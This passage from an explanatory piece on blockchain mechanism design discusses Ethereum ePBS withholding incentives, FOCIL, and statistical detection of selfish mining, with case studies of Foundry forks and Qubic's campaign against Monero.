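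In one past block by Titan, the trades and fees were worth 0.058 ether at the start of the slot. They became unprofitable after 3.5 seconds and would have lost 0.064 ether after eight seconds. Titan could not back out, but under the new rules it could have avoided the loss.

Mazorra and colleagues applied this test to 1.88 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. Withholding would have paid in 0.82% of them, rising to as much as about 6% on days with large price swings, when users most need their transactions to go through. The rate was 0.66% for Titan and 23.4% for a tiny builder that relied almost entirely on this kind of trading. Right after an empty slot, withholding would have paid in only about 0.3% of blocks, because part of the value of the missed transactions passes to the next block.

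These estimates are probably too low in one respect, because builders who could cancel losing trades would make larger ones. They may be too high in another, because large trades may themselves have moved the prices used in the estimate. Three of the four authors have an interest in the result, because they work at Flashbots, whose MEV-Boost the new auction would partly replace. Readers can check their data and reasoning.

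They also tested two repairs to the repair:

| Rule | Blocks worth withholding |
|---|---|
| Eight-second window, no penalty | 0.82% |
| Four-second window | Less than 0.41% |
| Two-second window | Less than 0.19% |
| Penalty of 0.075 ether | About 0.2% |
| Penalty of 0.5 ether | 0.107% |
| Penalty that adjusts, averaging 0.104 ether | 0.096% |

A shorter window leaves less time to send blobs and execute transactions, and a main reason for the new design was to allow more time for both. A fixed penalty also punishes builders with genuine connection trouble, discourages them from including blobs, and makes it harder for small builders to enter.

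The adjusting penalty rises after every withheld block and falls after every delivered one. With a target of 0.1% and the step size in the test, one withheld block raises it by about 0.0118 ether, and 999 delivered blocks bring it back down. Mazorra and a co-author describe a detailed version in *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, and developers discussed the idea in December 2025, according to the summary of *EIP-7732 Breakout Room Call #28*. The summary of protocol changes in EIP-7732 doesn't include such a penalty. If developers adopt one, they should calculate its griefing ratio, because a builder could withhold blocks to raise its competitors' penalty.

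In the forum discussion *The Free Option Problem in ePBS*, a supporter of the design replies that any system with a later deadline for blobs than for transactions gives builders this choice, including a version of MEV-Boost with separate deadlines. The supporter adds that searchers lose when blocks go missing and can switch to other builders, and that builders have to prepare a blob nobody else has seen, which large nodes would notice. The supporter concedes that the choice may be worth more than a simple estimate suggests, because a builder could sell the decision to the highest bidder after winning the block. Selling it might lead to fewer empty blocks, since traders who want the block to go through could also bid.

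#### Proposers who show one bid to another builder

Liu and colleagues examine a deviation by the proposer. A proposer usually asks relays for the best bid once, but when builders bid directly, it can look at the early bids, wait, and show them to other builders to get higher offers. Builders who expect this have a reason to hide how much they value the block.

In the model, when at least two builders are fast enough to respond, those with low valuations may all open with a bid of zero. Builders with high valuations bid more than they otherwise would, to persuade the proposer to settle at once. If every opening bid is zero, the proposer waits, its block is more likely to fail, and it earns less than in a simple sealed-bid auction.

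This is one of several equilibria, and the ordinary sealed-bid outcome is also possible if no more than one builder is fast or if waiting is risky enough. The model still points to an advantage for large staking companies, because their reputations make a promise not to shop bids around more credible. Liu and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to commit any proposer to a fixed policy on waiting and disclosure. In their small numerical examples, this raised proposers' revenue by 24.5% to 26.9% over a sealed-bid auction.

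#### Does the built-in auction concentrate builders further?

Wang, Feng and colleagues' model predicts that auctioning the right to build blocks favours builders who exploit users. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, and the four waiting pay fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5. A builder who only collects fees takes the first three and earns 65. If the fourth transaction can be exploited for 50, another builder can include it, its own attack transaction and the one paying 30, and earn 85. The second builder can always outbid the first. When the protocol instead picks validators at random to build their own blocks, an exploiter earns more per block but doesn't get to build more blocks.

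They then simulated 50 builders and 50 proposers over 1,000 blocks, with half the builders exploiting users. Proposers received 95.4% of the blocks' value, and builders divided the remainder very unequally. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one participant earns everything, was 0.8358 with the auction and 0.1749 without it.

The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that building the auction into Ethereum makes concentration worse, because the baseline has no builder auction, whereas Ethereum already has one through relays. The first coefficient also appears to measure builders' profits and the second proposers' income. The simulation does support the narrower point that replacing relays leaves the best builder's advantage in place, which fits the figures from BNB Smart Chain.

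Critics add that the deposit could make entry harder. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* objects to a capital requirement in a market that is already highly centralised. The minimum is only 1 ether, but a builder's balance must also cover its bid and any pending payments, so a builder needs at least 6 ether to bid 5. Small builders would find this requirement hardest to meet when bidding on the most valuable blocks.

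Defenders reply in *Trustless payments*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, that these costs are less severe than critics fear and that proposers can still buy blocks from builders without a deposit. They would rather have professional builders bear the risk than have each proposer keep a list of trusted relays. They also argue that builders could still withhold their blocks if the built-in payment were removed. Another supporter concedes in *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem* that no design can eliminate the incentive to use outside relays. Some of today's concentration among relays may therefore survive the upgrade.

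#### A separate repair for censorship

The built-in auction also leaves the choice of transactions to the builder, so Ethereum's developers have separately proposed FOCIL. Thiery (2025) explains in *ePBS 🤝 FOCIL compatibility* that FOCIL lets several validators per slot list transactions that the block must include, and argues that it works with the auction. The other validators refuse to vote for a block that omits a listed transaction without good reason. FOCIL is the main feature planned for Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026).

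A censor would then have to keep a transaction off every list instead of persuading one builder. An evaluator can test how much that would cost. If 16 validators make lists and each would leave a transaction out for 0.01 ether, the censor pays 0.16 ether per slot, or 1,152 ether a day. If even one of the 16 refuses the bribe, the transaction still gets in.

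## Watch the running chain, and know why deviations are hard to see

Some participants will try things that no pre-launch test of the repaired protocol covered, so an evaluator has to keep watching once the chain is running. Deviations are hard to see because the chain stores accepted blocks. A withheld block or an ignored vote leaves little or no trace, and any trace it does leave could also come from an ordinary fault.

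### What the chain doesn't record

A Bitcoin block identifies its miner only if the miner wants it to. Pools usually add a name tag, but Bahrani and Weinberg point out that a miner can use a new key for every block, so nobody can tell from the chain that two blocks came from the same miner. A public pool would find it harder to withhold blocks secretly because it has to tell its members which block to extend, and they would receive work built on a block that nobody else had seen. A company that runs its own machines doesn't have to send work to outsiders.

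Orphaned blocks are even harder to count. A Bitcoin node that already has a block at some height will store a rival block with equal work but won't announce it to its peers. The losing block may therefore reach only a few nodes.

The best surviving records of lost Bitcoin blocks are on other chains. Some smaller chains let Bitcoin miners reuse their hashing, which is called merge mining. Each block on such a chain keeps a copy of the Bitcoin header its miner was working on, and that copy survives even if the Bitcoin block doesn't. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) describes a tool that has recovered more than 2,200 lost Bitcoin blocks from these copies, many of which left no lasting trace on Bitcoin's own network.

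The tool also found that on 11 and 12 September 2025 Foundry, a pool with about 30% of Bitcoin's computing power, lost 20 blocks in roughly 20 hours, while no other pool lost any. All 20 met the full difficulty, yet they apparently never reached the Bitcoin network. Eighteen had timestamps 135 to 1,621 seconds earlier than the winning block at the same height. A selfish miner's withheld blocks would also look like this.

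However, none of the 20 blocks built on another, whereas blocks in a private branch would, and the pool lost about 46.9 bitcoins in subsidy. The most likely explanation is a fault in the pool's system for submitting blocks. An observer who saw only the accepted blocks would have seen Foundry's share fall from 29% to 18% for a day and then recover.

### When a message goes missing

On a proof-of-stake chain, anyone can see that a vote is missing, but not why. *Risk Sharing in Proof of Stake*, an essay on validator rewards, traces this to the Two Generals' Problem, in which two armies can communicate only over an unreliable link. If a message doesn't arrive, an observer can't tell whether the link or the other party failed.

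A protocol that can't assign blame for missing votes can still divide the loss among validators. Buterin's participation rule already cuts everyone's pay when votes are missing. The essay considers going further by paying the missing validators too, at the same reduced rate as everyone else. The idea is modeled on an ancient sea law under which all the merchants on a ship shared the loss if the crew threw one merchant's cargo overboard in a storm.

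Suppose again that 100 validators share 100 coins per round and a coalition of 60 ignores the votes of 10 others.

| Loss per round | Missing validators earn nothing | Missing validators earn the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 60 | 6 coins | 6 coins |
| The 10 victims | 10 coins | 1 coin |
| The 30 bystanders | 3 coins | 3 coins |
| Griefing ratio | 2.2 | 0.67 |

Under the second rule, the attack costs the coalition more than it costs everyone else, but validators lose little by not voting. If 10 validators switch off, they lose 1 coin in total and cost the other 90 a total of 9 coins, a griefing ratio of 9. A lone validator that stops voting loses only a hundredth of a coin, so it gains by stopping if sending a vote costs more than that. The rule compensates both victims and free riders because their missing votes look the same on the chain.

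An outside observer can learn a little more by comparing proposers. If a validator's connection is broken, its votes are missing from everyone's blocks. If its votes are missing only from certain proposers' blocks, those proposers may be leaving them out deliberately, or they may have a poor connection to that validator. The comparison fails when a majority is censoring the validator, because the majority can orphan every block that contains its votes.

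### Tests on the pattern of blocks

The simplest signal under proof of work is the orphan rate. If a pool with 35% of the mining power mines selfishly and loses every tie, about a quarter of all blocks mined are orphaned. Observers see a fork in Bitcoin at roughly one height in a thousand, so an attack on that scale would be obvious, but an occasional attack would be much harder to notice.

A second signal is the length of forks. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) summarises a simulation study that linked selfish mining to forks with an average height above 2. That threshold is too high to rely on, because the losing branch under Eyal and Sirer's strategy averages 1.4 blocks for a pool with 35% of the mining power and 1.8 for a pool with 40%.

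Long honest forks are also more common than a simple model predicts. If forks occurred independently at one height in a thousand, a two-block fork would occur about once in a million blocks. In a forum discussion of one such fork, Anthony Towns puts the observed frequency at about one in 150,000. He suggests that one-block forks may be much more common than they appear. If they occurred at one height in 390, the model would predict the frequency he reports.

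#### Runs of blocks by one miner

The third test needs only the accepted chain. Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024), in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, count how often the same miner produces two blocks in a row. If miners find blocks independently, a miner with a share h of T blocks should have about

(T − 1) × h²

such pairs. With 5,000 blocks and a 30% share, that is about 450, and an honest miner would exceed 491 only 5% of the time.

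Selfish mining raises the number of consecutive blocks from the same miner, because a selfish miner that wins a race releases several of its own blocks together. An honest miner with 36.7% of 5,000 accepted blocks should have about 670 pairs of consecutive blocks, but a selfish pool that reaches that share with 35% of the mining power would have about 1,290.

Li and colleagues applied the test to Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Bitcoin Cash and Monacoin, a Japanese cryptocurrency, from each chain's launch to the end of 2020. They divided each chain's history into periods of about 5,000 blocks and adjusted the results so that only about 5% of flagged miners should be false alarms.

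- **Monacoin:** about half of the miners failed the test in every period in which they were active. The figure was still above 46% after the researchers grouped addresses that seemed to have the same owner. Failures peaked in June and July 2018, shortly after an attack that the currency reported for 13 to 15 May, with losses of about $90,000.
- **Bitcoin Cash:** failures were common but erratic, with a peak in November 2018.
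- **Ethereum:** a smaller number of miners failed, mostly soon after launch and in 2018.
- **Bitcoin and Litecoin:** there was no comparable pattern.

The study also tested pairs of miners who had each passed alone, to look for cartels that share blocks early. It found two suspicious pairs on Bitcoin, one on Litecoin and many more on the other three chains. On Bitcoin Cash, the tests linked the four most powerful pools to each other.

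#### Two innocent explanations

Bahrani and Weinberg object to *Twisted by the Pools* (2022), an earlier version of the study, on the grounds that honest miners can produce the same pattern. Suppose a miner with 30% of the power is in an accidental tie and favours its own block, while the other miners split evenly. Its block survives 65% of the time, and in 46% of those cases (30/65) the miner also found the next block, compared with the usual 30%. Ties therefore produce extra pairs even when no one withholds blocks.

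The 2024 version adds a comparison with simulated chains in which network delay is the only cause of such correlations. Only a few miners should fail on those chains, even with blocks as frequent as Ethereum's or Monacoin's. Delay is therefore unlikely to explain why half of Monacoin's miners fail, though the size of the effect also depends on how miners behave during forks.

Changes in hash share are a more serious problem, because the test assumes a miner's share stays constant within each period. Suppose an honest miner has 10% of the power for half the period and 50% for the other half. Its average share of 30% implies about 450 pairs, but it will find about 2,500 × 0.01 + 2,500 × 0.25 = 650. Miners on small chains often come and go like this. In November 2018, when failures on Bitcoin Cash peaked, the currency was splitting in two and rival camps were moving large amounts of computing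 power onto it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that shares may vary within a period and leave the problem to later work.

The same error produced a false alarm on Bitcoin. *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts* (sorukumar, 2026) counted 33 runs of seven or more blocks by Foundry since 2021, against about 10 expected from the pool's average share of 24% over the whole period. A reply noted that the first of these runs came in November 2022, when Foundry already had close to 30%. With that share and a later starting date, the ratio of observed to expected runs fell from 3.17 to 1.19, which is within the range of chance.

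#### The fork of March 2026

Foundry drew suspicion again on 23 March 2026, when it produced seven blocks in a row and its branch replaced two blocks by the pools AntPool and ViaBTC. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) collected logs from a network of monitoring nodes. To one monitor, 9,914 neighbours announced AntPool's block, but only 36 announced Foundry's competing block. Most nodes received Foundry's first two blocks only after the third had made Foundry's branch the longest. Zawy12, a participant in the discussion, concluded that Foundry had withheld its blocks, probably on purpose.

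Three pieces of evidence suggest that Foundry didn't withhold its blocks. A miner in Foundry's pool shared the work instructions it had received, which show the pool mining on AntPool's block for about a second before switching to its own, and then doing the same with ViaBTC's block. Bitcoin's standard software doesn't pass on a competing block of equal work, so Foundry's blocks would have stopped spreading one step from the pool even if it hadn't withheld them. b10c also reproduced the sequence in a test network where nobody withheld blocks.

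Foundry had good reason to switch. A pool with 1% of the power has a 1% chance of finding the next block on either branch, but finding it on its own branch would earn two rewards instead of one. Zawy12 replied that a pool could gain as a selfish miner does by "accidentally" delaying new instructions to its members, and that no observer could prove intent. Zawy12 also conceded that a pool with 33% of the power and little help from other miners could only expect to break even.

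Strange behaviour during forks isn't always profitable. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* describes a group of pools that sent their members invalid work for 15 seconds or more during some races. This wasted the members' effort and didn't look like an attempt at selfish mining.

### Selfish mining that looks like a slow network

These tests can catch a miner that makes no effort to hide, but Bahrani and Weinberg designed their disguised variant to pass them. In their model, delay causes a fork at each height with the same small probability, whatever happened at earlier heights. Ordinary selfish mining breaks this independence by making a fork more likely just after another fork, because a miner who has orphaned one block often has more hidden blocks ready.

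Their variant restores the independence by giving up some opportunities. The miner chooses a target fork rate, β, and then handles its hidden blocks as follows:

1. If it needs a block to win a tie that is already under way, it publishes the block at once.
2. For any other hidden block, it makes a random choice. With probability β/P it holds the block until a rival appears at the same height, which creates a fork.
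3. Otherwise it publishes the block as soon as the previous height is public, before a rival can appear.

P is the miner's chance of having such a block at that height, given all the forks so far. If P is 16% and the target is 1%, the miner contests one in 16 of these blocks, so the chance of a fork at that height is 0.16 × 1/16 = 1%, the same as at every other height.

The miner's long-run share of accepted blocks is

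α − (1 − α − δ) × β,

where δ is the fraction of forks it wins. It profits if δ is greater than 1 − α. When it holds a single hidden block and loses every tie, it wins the fork by finding at least one of the next two blocks, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − α)². At α = 0.4 this is 64%, more than the 60% it needs. The two sides are equal at α = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. With a high enough fork rate the variant is profitable from about 35.9%.

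The disguise costs the miner most of its gain. For α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the results are:

| Strategy | Heights with an orphaned block | Share of accepted blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Following the protocol | None | 40% |
| Disguised, low fork rate | 1% | 40.04% |
| Disguised, highest fork rate | 16% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary selfish mining | 42% | 48.4% |

This weakens the argument that fear of a price fall protects a chain. That argument depends on users recognising an attack, which they could never do from the pattern of forks alone. A designer who claims incentive compatibility because users would notice any profitable deviation is therefore wrong. Fear of a price fall still has some deterrent effect in practice, because a disguised miner earns very little unless it raises the fork rate substantially. On Bitcoin, even a 1% fork rate would be ten times the rate observed now, and Bahrani and Weinberg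 accept that more orphans could gradually lower a currency's value.

They also doubt that a withholding miner could imitate natural timestamps, since its blocks are older than the ones they compete with. But miners can falsify timestamps, as F2Pool did on Ethereum. It is harder for them to fake the times at which independent nodes receive their blocks.

Little evidence supports the other half of the argument, that detection would make the price fall. Bahrani and Weinberg found it unclear whether F2Pool or the price of ether had suffered after the pool's admission. Deviations also can't always be disguised. The 2024 paper on cryptographic self-selection, a way for validators to draw their own turns in private, finds that profitable manipulation is detectable.

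### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computing power to outside tasks, used that power to mine Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic called the campaign a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. It reported selling the Monero it mined to buy back and destroy its own token, QUBIC, and to pay bonuses to miners. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, by Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim, reconstructs events up to 17 October.

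#### Finding Qubic's blocks

Monero's blocks carry no pool names, and each reward goes to a one-time address that outsiders can't link to its owner. Lee and Kim first looked for a pattern in a spare field that miners fill with arbitrary data, and found 13,000 blocks that looked like Qubic's. They then compared these with a list that Monero community members had compiled by monitoring Qubic's own network. The list included 12,989 of the 13,000 blocks, plus 782 that the pattern had missed.

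Qubic also published the view keys for its reward addresses after each week ended, so anyone could confirm which blocks had paid it. The final count was 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, an average share of 23.38%. Qubic's hourly share briefly approached or passed 50% a few times, but its daily and weekly shares never reached 51%, so it never held a sustained majority.

The community's list included 93 orphan blocks that the researchers' Monero nodes had never seen. An evaluator without the list and the keys would have missed them.

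#### What the withholding earned

Nobody outside Qubic could see when it was withholding blocks, so Lee and Kim looked for signs of it in orphaned blocks. They marked any stretch of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour, and joined stretches less than about six hours apart. This gave ten suspected periods, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.33%. Longer forks became more common when Qubic was highly active, whereas nearly all of Monero's forks at other times were one block long.

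Qubic varied its strategy. In three of the first four periods, it mostly released its blocks when it was one block ahead, as Eyal and Sirer's strategy prescribes. In the eighth and longest period, it often released them when it was two blocks ahead, which avoids risky ties. In the second period, its machines produced competing blocks at the same height six times in about 95 minutes, which wastes the pool's own work. The researchers suspect that the pool failed to coordinate jobs.

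When Qubic forced a tie, other miners almost never extended its block, so γ was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to slow propagation. With γ = 0 and 28.33% of the hash rate, basic selfish mining should yield 24.6% of the accepted blocks. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but still less than its share of the hash rate.

Because Monero's difficulty follows a sliding window, the researchers counted the gaps after each period as well:

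| | Accepted blocks | Expected from following the protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten suspected periods | 3,239 | 3,649.7 | −410.7 |
| Gaps after them | 7,806 | 7,855.3 | −49.3 |
| Total | 11,045 | 11,505.0 | −460.0 |

The researchers recalculated what difficulty would have been if the chain had kept its normal pace during the ten periods. By that estimate, lower difficulty gave Qubic about 461.8 extra blocks in the gaps between them. That halved its loss, but Qubic still earned 4.0% less than it would have by following the protocol. The researchers also tested 80 different definitions of a suspected period, and under every one Qubic earned less during those periods than its share of mining power warranted.

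The outcome fits the theory fairly well, since Qubic's average share of mining power was below the one-third threshold for a miner that loses ties. Its share exceeded a third in five of the ten periods. In two of those, its share of accepted blocks was higher than its share of mining power. In another two, the shares were about equal, and the fifth was the period with the coordination failure. The periods were short, some with only a few hundred blocks, so luck could account for much of the variation.

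#### The contest with Monero's community

Members of the Monero community connected to Qubic's network from several places and recorded the work it sent out and the solutions that came back. When they had enough data to rebuild a hidden block, they tried to broadcast it before Qubic did, because a private branch is worth much less to its owner once everyone can see it.

Qubic responded by encrypting the solutions. The first scheme was simple, and the observers recovered the key. Qubic then changed its methods and keys several times and rerouted its messages. Finally, it left the transactions out of the work it sent to its miners until it was ready to publish, so observers could no longer rebuild a block in time. Its network also appeared to become more centralised, with a few points handing out the work.

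Lee and Kim can't establish whether the community's broadcasts changed which blocks won, because the volunteers weren't part of any coordinated response by Monero's protocol. The contest also makes Qubic's strategy harder to infer, since Qubic may have released blocks early out of fear of exposure as much as by plan. Evaluators should not expect this much evidence next time, because Qubic announced its campaign, ran a partly open network and published its keys, and a secretive miner would do none of this.

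### Gains outside the block reward

A test that counted only block rewards would have shown no reason for Qubic to attack. At Monero's reward of 0.6 coins per block and a price of about $290, the 460 missing blocks were worth around $80,000. That is a modest cost for weeks of international publicity, and Lee and Kim suggest that the attention itself may have been valuable to Qubic.

An attacker may also want to damage the currency. Kroll and colleagues named this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make his own gold more valuable by contaminating America's reserves. Monero's price shows no sign of such damage from Qubic's campaign. It fell by 1.0% between 1 August and 17 October, while QUBIC's fell by 43.2%. But both prices might have moved differently without the campaign, so prices alone can't settle whether it damaged Monero.

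Bahrani and Weinberg mention a related strategy, in which a miner bets against the currency before it attacks. The miner then profits from a price fall instead of being deterred by it, though it still can't be sure how the market will react. They also note that a selfish miner sometimes holds a hidden branch several blocks long, which is a good moment to reverse a payment it has made. To account for all these motives, an evaluator can estimate how much the deviation costs per day. If it costs a few thousand dollars, the protocol's rewards alone won't prevent it.

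### What to record from launch

Monitoring has to begin before anything looks wrong. Lee and Kim started after Qubic's campaign was under way, so their record of the pool's work instructions covers only the last three weeks. The surviving data for many of the other miners' orphans didn't include the header that identifies the previous block. A new chain also has no history of normal orphan rates, so its developers should set alarm thresholds from a few quiet months of data. Choosing a test after a suspicious event makes a false alarm more likely, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find a rare one.

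| What to record | What an alarm justifies | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Every orphaned block in full, from nodes in several regions and from merge-mined chains | Looking for withholding or a network fault | Naming a culprit, or assuming that the count is complete |
| When each block first reached each node, and how many neighbours announced it | Asking why a block dated early arrived late | Calling the delay deliberate, since a relay fault looks the same |
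| The length of forks, and whether they come in clusters | Rejecting independent, accidental forks as the full explanation | Clearing the chain when there is no cluster, since a miner may be disguising its forks |
| Runs of blocks by one producer, with its hash share in the same weeks | A closer look at that producer | An accusation, if its share was changing or it favours its own blocks in ties |
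| The work that public pools send to their members | Saying which block a pool was extending, and when | Any conclusion about miners who work alone |
| Missing votes, listed by voter and by proposer | Asking certain proposers why one voter's votes are absent | Blaming the voter or the proposer for a single missing vote |
| Timestamp gaps, and empty slots at the ends of epochs | Suspecting manipulation of difficulty or of the random numbers | Estimating how much anyone gained |
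| The cost per day of each known deviation, at current prices | Warning exchanges to wait for more blocks before they accept payments | Predicting that an attack will happen |

An alarm based on one signal is a reason to collect the others, starting with the pool's instructions to its members, before anyone considers a penalty. It also matters who acts on the alarm. After the March fork, Zawy12 argued that the other miners should ignore two of Foundry's blocks whether or not the pool had meant to withhold them, and that more than half of the computing power would have to cooperate to deter future attacks. If miners had followed this proposal, a majority of the computing power would have orphaned valid blocks from a pool that had probably only favoured its own blocks in a tie.
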